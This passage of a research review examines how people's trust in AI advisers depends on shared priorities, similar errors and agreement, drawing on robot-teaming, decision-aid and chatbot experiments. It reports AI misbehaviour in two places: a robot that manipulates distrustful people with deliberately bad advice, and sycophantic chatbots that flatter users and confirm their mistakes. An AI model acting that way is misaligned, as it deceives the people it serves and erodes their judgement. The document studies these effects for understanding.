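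The trials also provide little evidence of whether the medics' trust was deserved. DARPA's call focuses mainly on human characteristics such as risk tolerance, rather than technical measures such as error rates. A medic might therefore trust a matched AI more even if its clinical decisions were worse.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people often abandon a statistical model after watching it make mistakes. A medic might forgive a mistake by an AI that shares her priorities, or fail to notice it because the choice looks like one she would have made. Smith and colleagues call for studies that track trust in a matched AI over repeated use, including after errors. Such a study could have a matched AI and an unmatched one make the same error, such as overlooking internal bleeding, and then test whether medics still let each one choose the next patient.

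## A search robot that learns its teammate's priorities

Engineers set the priorities of the medics' AIs in advance, using answers to a questionnaire. An AI could instead start without knowing its user's priorities and infer them from what she does. Bhat, Shi, Lyons and Yang (2023) tested such an agent with 54 students at the University of Michigan in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*. Students trusted it much more than agents with fixed priorities, but only when those fixed priorities weren't based on data about people like them.

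The experiments used a video game. The player is a soldier who searches 40 sites in a town, some of which hide a gunman. A drone scans each site and reports the chance that a gunman is inside. The player can walk straight in or send for an armoured robot, which takes about 15 seconds to arrive. A player who meets a gunman without the robot loses 5 points of health. An AI agent recommends whether to use the robot, and the player accepts or rejects the advice. She then sees what happened and moves a slider to show how much she trusts the agent's recommendations.

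Players had to finish quickly and protect the soldier's health, but they decided how to weigh the two, so no single recommendation was right for everyone. The agent also had information that players lacked about where gunmen were likely to be, so it could do more than agree with them. Players always had the final say, which makes this a study of advice-taking rather than delegation.

### Inferring priorities from accepted and rejected advice

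The model gives each person a health weight, w, between 0 and 1, and gives time the remaining weight:

reward = −w × (health cost) − (1 − w) × (time cost)

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated the same task with a penalty of 10 for meeting a gunman unprotected and 10 for using the robot. Suppose the chance of a gunman is 50 per cent. For a cautious player with a health weight of 0.8, the expected reward is −0.8 × 5 = −4 for walking in and −0.2 × 10 = −2 for using the robot, so she does better with the robot. For a hastier player with a weight of 0.6, it is −3 for walking in and −4 for using the robot, so she does better to walk in.

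People don't always choose the better action. The model assumes that a player deciding for herself chooses action a over the alternative b with probability

q = exp(κE[R(a)]) ÷ (exp(κE[R(a)]) + exp(κE[R(b)]))

where E[R] is the expected reward and κ measures how reliably she picks the better option. At κ = 0 she chooses at random. At κ = 1, the value in the simulations, the cautious player walks in 12 per cent of the time and the hasty one 73 per cent.

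Trust, t, also runs from 0 to 1. The model assumes that a player follows the advice with probability t simply because she trusts it, and otherwise decides for herself:

chance of accepting = t + (1 − t)q

chance of rejecting = (1 − t)(1 − q)

Here q is the chance that she would have chosen the recommended action anyway. After each site, the agent multiplies its belief in each possible health weight by the chance that a player with that health weight would have done what she did. It then rescales the beliefs to add up to 1. This method is called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning because it works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that could explain it.

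Suppose the agent considers only the two players above, thinks them equally likely, puts trust at 0.5 and recommends walking in.

| | Cautious (w = 0.8) | Hasty (w = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief beforehand | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of accepting | 56% | 87% |
| Chance of rejecting | 44% | 13% |
| Belief if she rejects | 77% | 23% |
| Belief if she accepts | 39% | 61% |

The agent uses its average belief as its estimate of her weight. That estimate starts at 0.70, rises to 0.75 if she rejects the advice and falls to 0.68 if she accepts it. The real agent does the same calculation over the whole range of weights.

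Acceptance changes the estimate less because a trusting player may follow advice that conflicts with her priorities. If trust were 0.9 instead of 0.5, her acceptance would leave the estimate at almost exactly 0.70. The agent therefore learns less about a player the more she trusts it, so a wrong first guess about a very trusting player could last a long time.

The agent can also mistake a player's factual belief for a priority. A player who suspects the drone misses gunmen will send for the robot more often, and the agent will infer that she cares more about health.

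### How trust rises and falls in the model

The agent also needs to estimate trust. The model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the range 0 to 1 whose average is α ÷ (α + β). Each success adds vˢ to α, and each failure adds vᶠ to β. These values all differ from person to person.

Suppose vˢ is 1, vᶠ is 2, and a player starts with α and β both at 2, so her average trust is 0.5. A success raises her trust to 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, while a failure lowers it to 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. Later, when α is 20 and β is 10, a failure lowers it only from 0.67 to 0.63. Each outcome therefore changes her trust less as she gains experience. Guo and Yang introduced this approach in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) and found that it predicted most participants' ratings accurately.

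A recommendation succeeds if its outcome is at least as good, by the player's own weights, as the alternative's would have been. Suppose the agent recommends walking in and there is a gunman inside. A player with a health weight of 0.8 loses 8, but would have lost only 2 by using the robot, so the advice failed. A player with a weight of 0.3 loses 3 instead of 7, so the advice succeeded for her even though her soldier was shot. In the model, a difference in priorities between agent and player lowers trust by causing failures like the first player's.

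Judging by outcomes can also lower trust in an agent with exactly the right priorities. Suppose a very cautious player, with a weight of 0.9, reaches a site with a 30 per cent chance of a gunman. Her loss is 1 if she uses the robot and averages 2.7 if she walks in, so the agent rightly recommends the robot. But seven times in ten there is no gunman, and she will feel that she waited for nothing. In the simulations by Bhat and colleagues, trust between an extremely cautious person and an equally cautious agent was generally low for this reason.

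The definition of success is hard to carry over to other tasks. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) points out that designing a performance measure for each new task takes a lot of work and a deep understanding of the task. An intensive-care doctor who gives a bed to one of two patients couldn't use this definition at all if they never learn how the other patient would have done with the bed.

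### Three agents

Each student played three missions, one with each of three agents, in varying order and without knowing how the agents differed. The non-learner assumed that the student's weights were the same as its own. The non-adaptive learner estimated the student's weights and used them to predict the student's trust and behaviour, but still chose its recommendations according to its own weights. The adaptive learner estimated the student's weights and adopted them as its own.

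All three agents planned ahead, taking into account how a recommendation would affect what the student did and how much she would trust the next one. Better predictions could therefore change even the non-adaptive learner's advice. They could also help an agent manipulate people. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), Guo, Shi and Yang simulated people who respond to distrust by doing the opposite of what a robot recommends. A robot can steer such people with deliberately bad advice. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), Bhat, Lyons and colleagues write that their own model of behaviour removes this problem as long as the human and the robot have the same values. That condition doesn't hold for an agent that learns a person's priorities but keeps its own.

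### Starting without a good guess

For 24 of the students, the agent began by treating every health weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The table gives average results, with trust converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust during the mission | 42 | 45 | 65 |
| Trust after the last site | 33 | 35 | 64 |
| Recommendations accepted, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
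| Intention to rely on the agent, out of 7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Students trusted the adaptive learner more than either of the others, accepted more of its advice and were more willing to rely on it. They also felt less frustrated and believed they had performed better. Learning a student's priorities made almost no difference unless the agent acted on them.

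Actual performance did not differ significantly between agents. The researchers calculated it from the health and time remaining at the end, weighted by the preference each student had stated before the mission. Bhat and colleagues suggest that students usually had enough information to decide well without the agent, so they acted much the same with every agent. If so, the adaptive learner earned trust by recommending what students were going to do anyway. A six-point improvement could still be real, because performance varied by 14 to 19 points between students, which makes 24 people too few to detect it reliably.

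The result also has less support than you might expect from the number of publications. The 2024 book chapter describes the same 24 students. The 2023 report found the same pattern among 12 engineering students, but data collection was still under way, so those 12 may be among the 24.

### Starting with a good guess

For the other 30 students, the agent started from a typical distribution of weights, which the researchers had estimated from an earlier group of players. This distribution leaned towards protecting health.

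| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust during the mission | 73 | 71 | 72 |
| Trust after the last site | 81 | 76 | 76 |
| Recommendations accepted, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on the agent, out of 7 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Workload | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |

The benefit of adapting disappeared. The only significant difference was that students were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments made the adaptive learner harder to predict. But they compared the agents on seven main measures. If those measures were independent and the agents equally good, at least one significant difference would appear by chance about 30 per cent of the time.

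A good initial guess seems to have removed the benefit mainly by improving the agents that did not adapt, because they kept the weights set by that guess. Without data, they had to weight health and time equally. Under the costs in the simulations, walking in has the higher expected reward for an agent with equal weights unless a gunman is certain. If the game's costs were similar, the 24 students compared the adaptive learner with two agents that most of them would have found reckless. The agents that the 30 students compared it with already had a typical student's priorities.

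The robot that didn't learn but had typical priorities earned average trust of 73, compared with 65 for the adaptive learner that started from nothing. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups of students, but it suggests that matching the group's priorities was enough to earn trust, as it may also have been for the American medics.

A typical profile works well only when people are alike. If half of an agent's users had a health weight of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, an agent set to the average of 0.6 would suit neither group. Bhat and Shi expect individual learning to matter more among people who vary more than the students they studied. That seems likely, but they did not test it.

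### Trust over the course of a mission

The students rated their trust after every site. Among the 24 students, final trust in the two agents that kept their own priorities was about ten points below its average for the mission, while final trust in the adaptive learner was level with its average. These students seem to have lost trust in the mismatched agents as the missions went on. Among the 30 students, final trust in all three agents was above its average. The last rating may partly reflect what happened at the last site, but chance at one site is unlikely to explain a pattern across whole groups.

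A person who delegates repeatedly may therefore discover that the AI's priorities differ from hers, even if nobody tells her what they are. The students may not have recognised the mismatch, though. The researchers asked them about trust, reliance and workload, but not whether the agent shared their priorities. A student whose soldier kept getting shot while following the agent's advice could easily have concluded that the agent was bad at finding gunmen.

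*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) also found that people who watched a robot arm clear a table trusted it more when it succeeded and less when it failed. The robot started with easy objects to build trust, then moved on to harder ones when trust was high. People who watched it pick up a water bottle learned little about whether it would drop a wine glass.

Some people's trust hardly responds to experience. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, found three patterns of trust in an earlier version of the search game. "Bayesian decision makers" steadily adjusted their trust to match the agent's performance, "oscillators" had trust that swung up and down, and "disbelievers" trusted the agent little throughout. Disbelievers were less extroverted and less agreeable, and had expected less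 of the agent. Even if an agent learned a disbeliever's priorities perfectly, that person might not trust it more.

### When the risk is low

In the simulations, a mismatch in priorities mattered much more when gunmen were common. If an agent that favours speed advises a cautious person to walk into a site, she has no reason to complain unless a gunman attacks her. When each site had a 30 per cent chance of a gunman, even mismatched agents could keep fairly high trust, but at 70 per cent they lost much of it. Bhat and colleagues conclude that shared values are necessary for trust only when the risk is high.

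The simulated people trusted the agent according to the researchers' formula, so these results show what the model implies rather than how people behave. In the students' game, every mission had gunmen at 23 of the 40 sites, which counts as high risk, and the experiments never compared it with a safer town. If the conclusion holds for people, a doctor could come to trust a triage system over several quiet nights, even though she would reject its priorities if two patients needed the same bed.

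The book chapter also questions whether an agent should adopt its user's priorities, since those priorities may not be best for the mission. The students' results can't answer this question, because the researchers scored each team by the student's own preferences. A student who cared only about health would have scored well by sending for the robot at every site, even if her commander needed the town searched quickly.

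### Limits of the game and later work

The participants were students in their early twenties, and their mistakes hurt nobody. They chose between two actions with two goals at stake, which made their priorities easy to infer. A triage doctor may weigh urgency, life expectancy, fairness and her duty to existing patients, and an agent would need to see many more decisions to learn how much each matters to her. While it learned, its advice would fit her priorities poorly. The students completed forty practice sites in at most 25 minutes of playing time, but a hospital could hardly use forty real decisions about contested beds as practice.

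The experiments also assumed that a person's priorities stay the same throughout a mission. In *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (University of Michigan, 2024), Bhat proposed dropping this assumption as the next step, because people running out of time may start to take more risks. In *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025) used answers from online workers to estimate how the weights change with the situation. In simulations, an agent with changing weights earned more trust and performed better than one with constant weights, especially in missions with a wider range of situations. They describe this as a starting point for a study with people, but Bhat's *Publications* list includes no such study so far.

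## When there is a right answer: machines that err as people do, and machines that agree too readily

Players in the search game chose their own priorities, such as how much to value their soldier's health, so there was no right answer. Many other decisions do have one, and an AI that decides as its user does will repeat her mistakes. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested how people respond to a machine that makes mistakes similar to their own. Participants thought better of it than of an equally accurate machine that made different mistakes, and deferred to it more often when it disagreed with them. But the machine that made different mistakes improved their answers slightly more.

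### Machines with chosen mistakes

The experiment used three prediction tasks with yes-or-no answers: whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again, whether a criminal defendant reoffended within two years, and whether a person in a photograph was over 21. Each task had 50 real cases with known answers. First, 305 people answered without help. On average they were right 59 per cent of the time about dating and crime and 72 per cent about age, but there were some cases that almost everyone got right and others that most people got wrong.

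The researchers then built 18 decision aids without training any model. For each aid, they changed some of the right answers to wrong ones. The human-like aids were wrong in the cases people most often got wrong, the complementary aids only in the cases people most often got right, and a third kind at random. Some aids were as accurate as a majority vote of the first group (60 per cent for crime, 64 per cent for dating and 76 per cent for age), and the others were right 84 per cent of the time.

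Two defendants illustrate the difference between the aids: a 27-year-old man charged with domestic violence, who had three earlier crimes, and a 34-year-old woman charged with possessing cocaine, who had twelve. About nine in ten people predicted that each would reoffend, as did the human-like aid. The complementary aid predicted that neither would. Only the woman reoffended, so each aid was wrong once, but few people would make the complementary aid's mistake.

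Another 596 people each used one aid for all 50 cases. For each case, they answered, saw the aid's answer and then gave a final answer. After each of the first 25 cases, they learned whether they and the aid were right. In the last 25, they got no feedback but gained or lost 10 cents per answer.

### What people thought of the machines, and what they did

Participants rated the human-like aids 0.4 points more useful and 0.6 points more predictable than the complementary ones on a five-point scale. They also thought the human-like aids were about 6 percentage points more accurate, although both kinds were equally accurate and everyone had read an accuracy figure at the start.

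Participants seem to have penalised the complementary aids for their strange mistakes more than they rewarded the human-like ones. Their average estimate of accuracy was 74 per cent for the human-like aids, 72 for the random ones and 68 for the complementary ones. If the groups were the same size, the true average was about 75 for all three types. The human-like aids scored significantly higher than the random ones only on predictability.

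Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also counted how often people switched to the aid's answer.

| | Human-like aids | Random aids | Complementary aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the aid disagreed with the first answer | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| Share of those cases where the participant switched | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Net rise in agreement with the aid, over all cases | 10 points | 13 points | 14 points |

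People gave way to a human-like aid more readily, but it disagreed with them so seldom that it changed fewer of their answers overall.

The difference in switching may come from participants' confidence in their own answers rather than their trust in the aid. At the lower level of accuracy, the human-like aid always gave the answer that most people gave, so anyone who disagreed with it had chosen the less popular answer and may have been unsure of it. People who disagreed with the complementary aid often held the majority view and had less reason to doubt themselves. Asking participants how confident they were before showing them each piece of advice would help separate the two explanations.

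When an aid contradicted them, people accepted its advice more often if the aid was human-like than if it was complementary, whether or not the advice was correct. Combined estimates from the researchers' statistical model put acceptance of correct advice at about 47 per cent for the human-like aids and 36 per cent for the complementary aids. For wrong advice, the figures were about 34 per cent and 12 per cent. The complementary aids made their mistakes in easy cases, where people could spot them.

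The aids made errors like those of people in general but were not matched to the individual participant's values, so the experiment tests a different kind of similarity from that of the matched AIs in the battlefield trials. Its contrasts were also starker than those a real product is likely to offer, and the participants were online workers rather than judges.

### Why a machine with the same errors cannot correct them

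Suppose the night doctor has to predict whether each of 100 patients would survive on an ordinary ward, and gets 80 right. She can consult one of two AIs, each of which also gets 80 right. One is wrong about the same 20 patients as she is, and the other is wrong about 20 patients she got right.

| | AI with the same errors | AI with different errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 60 |
| Only the doctor right | 0 | 20 |
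| Only the AI right | 0 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Her score if she takes only correct advice | 80 | 100 |
| Her score if she takes only wrong advice | 80 | 60 |

The first AI never disagrees with her, so she scores 80 however much she trusts it. The second could correct all 20 of her mistakes, but it could also lead her to change 20 right answers to wrong ones. If she accepts its advice in half of their disagreements at random, she corrects ten mistakes, makes ten new ones and still scores 80. Her score rises only if she accepts its advice more often when she is wrong than when she is right. If she accepted correct advice 36 per cent of the time and wrong advice 12 per cent of the time, the rates estimated for the complementary aids, she would score about 85.

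*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. If people tend to follow advice that corrects their mistakes, a designer should offer recommendations more often in the cases that people get wrong. Otherwise, it may be better to withhold some recommendations. A doctor who can't tell good advice from bad therefore has a sound reason to prefer the AI that makes the same mistakes she does, because it can't make her decisions worse.

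If she delegates all 100 forecasts, she gets 80 right with either AI, so she gains nothing from the second AI's errors being different from hers. If she delegates only the cases she finds hardest, the second AI could correct many of her mistakes, while the first would make the same ones.

### The conflict between being trusted and being useful

In the experiment, final answers were slightly more accurate with the complementary aids, but the difference was barely statistically significant and the researchers had not planned to test it. The complementary aids helped in hard cases but led some people away from right answers in easy ones. The human-like aids did the reverse, mainly helping the few people who had got an easy case wrong. People with human-like aids also came closer to the best score that they and the aid could have reached together.

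A designer can therefore make an aid that people rate highly and often defer to, or one that is more often right where they are wrong. The second is more useful only if people take its advice, and they are less willing to because it makes mistakes that a person wouldn't. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest a human-like aid when a particular piece of advice must have a strong influence, and a complementary one when the aim is to influence as many decisions as possible.

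Real systems fall between these extremes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), panels of three people got 62.5 per cent of a set of AI safety judgements right and a language model got 65.3 per cent. Someone who could always pick the right answer when either source had it would have reached 78 to 79 per cent. If the mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been about 87 per cent, so the people and the model shared some mistakes but far from all. Combining two different AI models in the same way would have reached only 74.9 per cent, so either model would have gained more from being paired with people than with the other model.

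Getting an AI to err differently from people on request is harder. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that language models and people tended to err in the same direction when forecasting events and predicting the results of social science studies. Telling the models to anticipate human errors, or to reason against the obvious answer, did not reliably change this.

### AI systems that side with their users

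The aids' answers were fixed before anyone used them, whereas a chatbot can adjust its answer to what the user has just said. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with, flatter or validate users too much, and it makes a model resemble whichever user it is talking to.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy is. Across 11 models, the AI endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

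They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds. They told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The table compares the agreeing version with the disapproving one in the live chats.

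| Rating | Difference with the agreeing AI |
|---|---|
| How far participants felt in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |
| Trust in the AI's performance | 8% higher |
| Trust in the AI's morality | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

Participants who wrote to the other person in the conflict apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of cases after a disapproving reply and 50 per cent after an agreeing one. In one experiment, the researchers labelled the same replies as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the label did not significantly change how much agreement swayed them.

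Participants also often called the agreeing AI objective or fair, about as often as other participants described the disapproving AI that way. Those who saw an adviser as more objective were affected more by its agreement. So people seemed to treat the AI's agreement as an outside opinion, even though it had instructions to take their side.

It is not certain that agreement damaged the participants' judgement. In the imagined conflicts, the only measure of who was right was a forum's verdict. For the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right.

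Two other experiments used tasks with checkable answers. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. One chatbot confirmed the student's misconceptions and the other corrected them, but they were otherwise meant to behave alike. With the agreeing chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, followed unhelpful advice more often and ended with worse programs. Students in this small study did not trust the agreeing chatbot more, however. They rated both equally reliable, and 71 per cent noticed no difference between them.

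Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people what rule the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed. The rule was that all three were even. A participant who guessed "increases by 2" might then see 8, 10, 12, which fits both her guess and the true rule, so it wouldn't show her that she was wrong. A sequence of even numbers unrelated to her guess probably would have.

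| How the AI chose new sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, not told how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot worked about as badly as one designed to confirm every guess. More people dropped out before their final rating when the sequences were random, which may exaggerate the contrast a little. The paper shows the harm of agreement, but it doesn't show whether agreement makes a chatbot more appealing, because it reports people's confidence in their guesses and not their trust in the chatbot.

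### Shared values, or a liking for agreement

Under the theory of salient value similarity, people would trust a sycophantic AI because it seems to share their values. Its agreement is poor evidence that it does, because an AI that supports whoever is speaking has no stable priorities to share. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave chatbots 1,591 pairs of accounts, each pair describing the same conflict from opposite sides. A chatbot instructed to be strongly sycophantic cleared both parties of blame in 63 per cent of the pairs, compared with 25 per cent for the same model without those instructions and 19 per cent for a version told to put accuracy before agreement.

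The user sees the AI take only her side. She may conclude that it thinks as she does, in which case her trust comes from a perceived similarity that isn't real. Or she may just enjoy hearing that she was right. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations, because they measured trust in the AI's integrity but not whether participants thought it shared their values. A good test would be to show participants that the same AI had also sided with the other person. If they had trusted it because they thought it shared their values, their trust should fall sharply.

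A third possibility is that people lost trust in the disapproving AI rather than gained trust in the agreeing one. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because, they explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. Naveed and Fain did include an ordinary chatbot. In their first study, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. People trusted the version that put accuracy first less than the ordinary one, by about half a point out of 5, and rated it less respectful. They trusted the two sycophantic versions no more than the ordinary one.

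The ordinary chatbot was already agreeable. On one test it took the user's stated view 72 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the accuracy-first version, so further agreement may have added little. The accuracy-first version, which participants trusted less, was the most reliable when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. It ended with the right answer on 82 per cent of questions, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary chatbot and 9 per cent for the most sycophantic one. But participants never saw those questions, so they did not knowingly choose the less accurate machine. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of agreement and tone, since their instructions changed both.

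*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) suggests that a chatbot's tone matters to trust. It asked people to rate chatbots on three aspects of sycophancy and on trust. Trust had almost no correlation with uncritical agreement, but it correlated at about 0.25 with the chatbot's excitement and at −0.26 or lower with fawning. This does not fit well with the idea that agreement by itself earns trust, though people who call a chatbot's agreement uncritical have already noticed the problem with it.

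Together, these experiments show that people dislike an AI that tells them they are wrong, but they provide little evidence about whether people trust an AI that shares their values. In studies of value similarity, a preference for a matching AI could be just a preference for agreement, unless participants see how the AI decides cases on which they have expressed no view.

### When agreement is good evidence

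Trusting an AI because it resembles you can still be defended. Someone who can't check an AI's record can compare its answers with her own, and if she is usually right, an AI that usually agrees with her is probably reliable too.

The reply is sound as far as it goes. Suppose the night doctor gets 80 per cent of yes-or-no forecasts right, and doesn't know whether an AI is right 90 or 60 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are independent of hers, the better AI agrees with her when both are right or both wrong:

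0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The same sum gives 0.56 for the worse AI. Over 50 patients, she can expect to agree about 37 times with the better AI and 28 times with the worse one, which is a useful difference.

If she is right only half the time, both AIs agree with her half the time and she learns nothing from their agreement. Novices are in this position, or a worse one if they share a popular misconception, as the students with faulty programs did. Agreement also misleads her when the AI's mistakes overlap with hers. If she makes 20 mistakes in 100 cases, and an AI makes the same 20 and 20 more of its own, the AI is right only 60 per cent of the time but agrees with her 80 per cent of the time, more often than the good independent one. Agreement can help her rule out a bad AI, but it can't help her recognise one better than herself, because a perfect AI would agree with her only 80 times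 in 100, while an exact copy of her would agree every time.

The AI must also reach its answer without knowing hers. If it repeats whatever she says, it agrees every time whether it is good or bad. Batista and Griffiths prove a related result for a person who asks for evidence. Write p(h) for her belief in a hypothesis h, and suppose the AI invents each piece of evidence d to fit a hypothesis that she has drawn from her own beliefs. If she takes it for independent evidence, then on average

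E[p(h | d)] = p(h)

A population of such people gets no closer to the truth, even though each person becomes more confident in the hypothesis she happened to start with.

The participants who used the synthetic aids had read how accurate their aid was and seen its result in 25 cases, yet they still underestimated the accuracy of the complementary aids. People apparently keep using similarity as a cue even when they have better evidence.

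On questions of value, agreement doesn't need this defence, because there is no further fact for it to predict. The doctor still has to know that the AI's ranking of goals is its own and will stay the same for the next patient. To find out more, she and the AI can each decide a set of cases before seeing the other's answers, and she can then look at where they disagree. A disagreement may reveal a difference in priorities or a mistake by one of them. The next section describes people who choose an adviser because it disagrees with them.

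## Sharing the user's decision or sharing the user's reasons

An AI can share its user's decisions, reasons or both. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park and colleagues separated these possibilities by asking 121 people which of three AI advisers they would consult about everyday dilemmas. People most often chose the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. This preference disappeared when they considered delegating work to the advisers.

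### Three advisers from one questionnaire

Participants in Britain and the United States first completed a standard questionnaire of 21 short descriptions of people, rating how similar each person was to themselves on a six-point scale. The answers give scores for ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle with conflicting ones on opposite sides. Benevolence (care for people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) lie opposite achievement and power, and self-direction lies opposite security and conformity.

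Each of the eight dilemmas set two opposing values against each other. In one, your best friend Maya is anxious about her 30th birthday party, but you are burned out and behind on a presentation for Monday. Benevolence favours going to the party, and achievement favours staying at home to prepare. A language model wrote four replies, using each value to argue for each decision. The table paraphrases the replies.

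| | Reason: care for Maya | Reason: your own success |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | She feels vulnerable and needs you there | Keeping a hard commitment under pressure builds your reputation |
| Stay at home | You are too drained to be good company, so see her when you can be | Rest and preparation protect your standing at work |

If a participant scored higher on benevolence than on achievement, the researchers treated going to the party as the decision her values favoured. The full-match adviser told her to go for Maya's sake, the decision match told her to go for her reputation, and the reason match told her to stay at home for Maya's sake. She never saw the fourth reply. For a participant who scored higher on achievement, the full match recommended staying at home to prepare, and the other two advisers changed accordingly. Each adviser kept to its pattern in all eight dilemmas.

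These dilemmas are not typical of everyday life. The researchers started with 200 and used two language models to sort them. One model classified only 57 as having opposing values, and the other only 49. More often, the values were neighbours on the circle, such as caring for one person and being fair to everyone.

The questionnaire is also only a rough guide to what each participant would decide. It has 21 descriptions, about two for each value, so changing one answer by one step can move a value's score by half a point. For about a third of participants, the scores for the competing values differed by about a point or less on average. Participants never said what they would do about Maya's party, and someone who usually puts friends first may still think this presentation matters more.

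### Whom people would ask

After reading the three replies to a dilemma, participants chose the adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision.

| Adviser | Recommends what their values favour | Argues from their values | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason match | No | Yes | 40% |
| Full match | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Decision match | Yes | No | 29% |

The reason match led each of the others by a statistically significant margin. Park and colleagues suggest that people may seek advice partly to consider alternatives, and may value one that appeals to something they care about.

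But the result doesn't show that people wanted an adviser that shared their reasons. The full match and the decision match made the same recommendation and differed only in their reasons, and participants chose them about equally often. The reason match was the only adviser to recommend the other option, so an adviser that gave the fourth reply, with the opposite decision and the opposite reasons, might have been just as popular.

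People may not have wanted disagreement either. Together, the full match and the decision match received 60 per cent of the choices. Suppose participants simply chose an adviser that agreed with what they would have done, and the questionnaire predicted that decision correctly 60 per cent of the time. When the prediction was right, the full match and the decision match would both agree with the participant and split those choices, getting 30 per cent each. When it was wrong, only the reason match would agree, so it would get the remaining 40 per cent. The actual shares were almost exactly these. To test this explanation, researchers could ask participants for their own decision before showing them any replies.

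Participants explained in writing why they preferred their overall favourite. The most common explanation, given by 31 of the 95 people whose answers the researchers analysed, was that the adviser matched their own thinking, values or choices. Of those 31, twelve had preferred the decision match, ten the reason match and nine the full match.

The reason match may also have given some people a good excuse for acting in their own interest. Most participants (88 per cent) put universalism and benevolence above achievement and power, so in half of the dilemmas the reason match usually gave them unselfish reasons for the more self-interested option. For example, it recommended taking a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics because they could press for better conduct from inside. Participants preferred the reason match more strongly in these dilemmas than in the others. The idea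 of moral wiggle room, which Hüholt and Szech applied to delegation, would predict this, since such advice lets people benefit themselves and still feel principled.

The full match may have done no better than the decision match because differences in reasoning were hard to notice. A separate group of people who checked the replies identified the recommended option 98 per cent of the time. But when they compared two replies with the same recommendation, they rated the difference between the reasons at an average of only 3.02 on a scale from 1 (the same) to 5 (clearly different).

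### New tasks, and refusing every adviser

In the second part of the study, participants considered using the same advisers for six tasks: handling a disagreement with someone close, dealing with a hostile comment online, making an apology, dividing $1,000 among charities, choosing job applicants and moderating a forum. For each task, they said which adviser, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would let act for them. They also read messages from five friends who wanted advice, and chose either to write back themselves or to let an adviser draft a reply they could edit.

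Among people who chose an adviser, the full match was now 6 points more popular than the reason match, after being 8 points less popular in the first part. This shift was statistically significant, but the 6-point lead was not. Participants therefore no longer preferred the reason match, but they did not clearly prefer another adviser either.

The full match's lead was smallest when the AI would act for participants, at 1.6 points, compared with 6.7 for consulting and 8.9 for drafting. This does not fit Park and colleagues' suggestion that people may focus more on an AI's decisions when it will act for them, which would predict the largest lead for acting. The preference had already shifted for consulting, where participants would still make every decision themselves.

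The two parts differed in more than the AI's role. In the first, participants read the advice before choosing. In the second, they had to judge how each adviser would handle a new situation, relying on memory and a recap of its earlier decisions. If the questionnaire predicted 60 per cent of their decisions, the full match had agreed with them 60 per cent of the time and the reason match 40 per cent, which would have made the full match the safer choice for advice they couldn't see.

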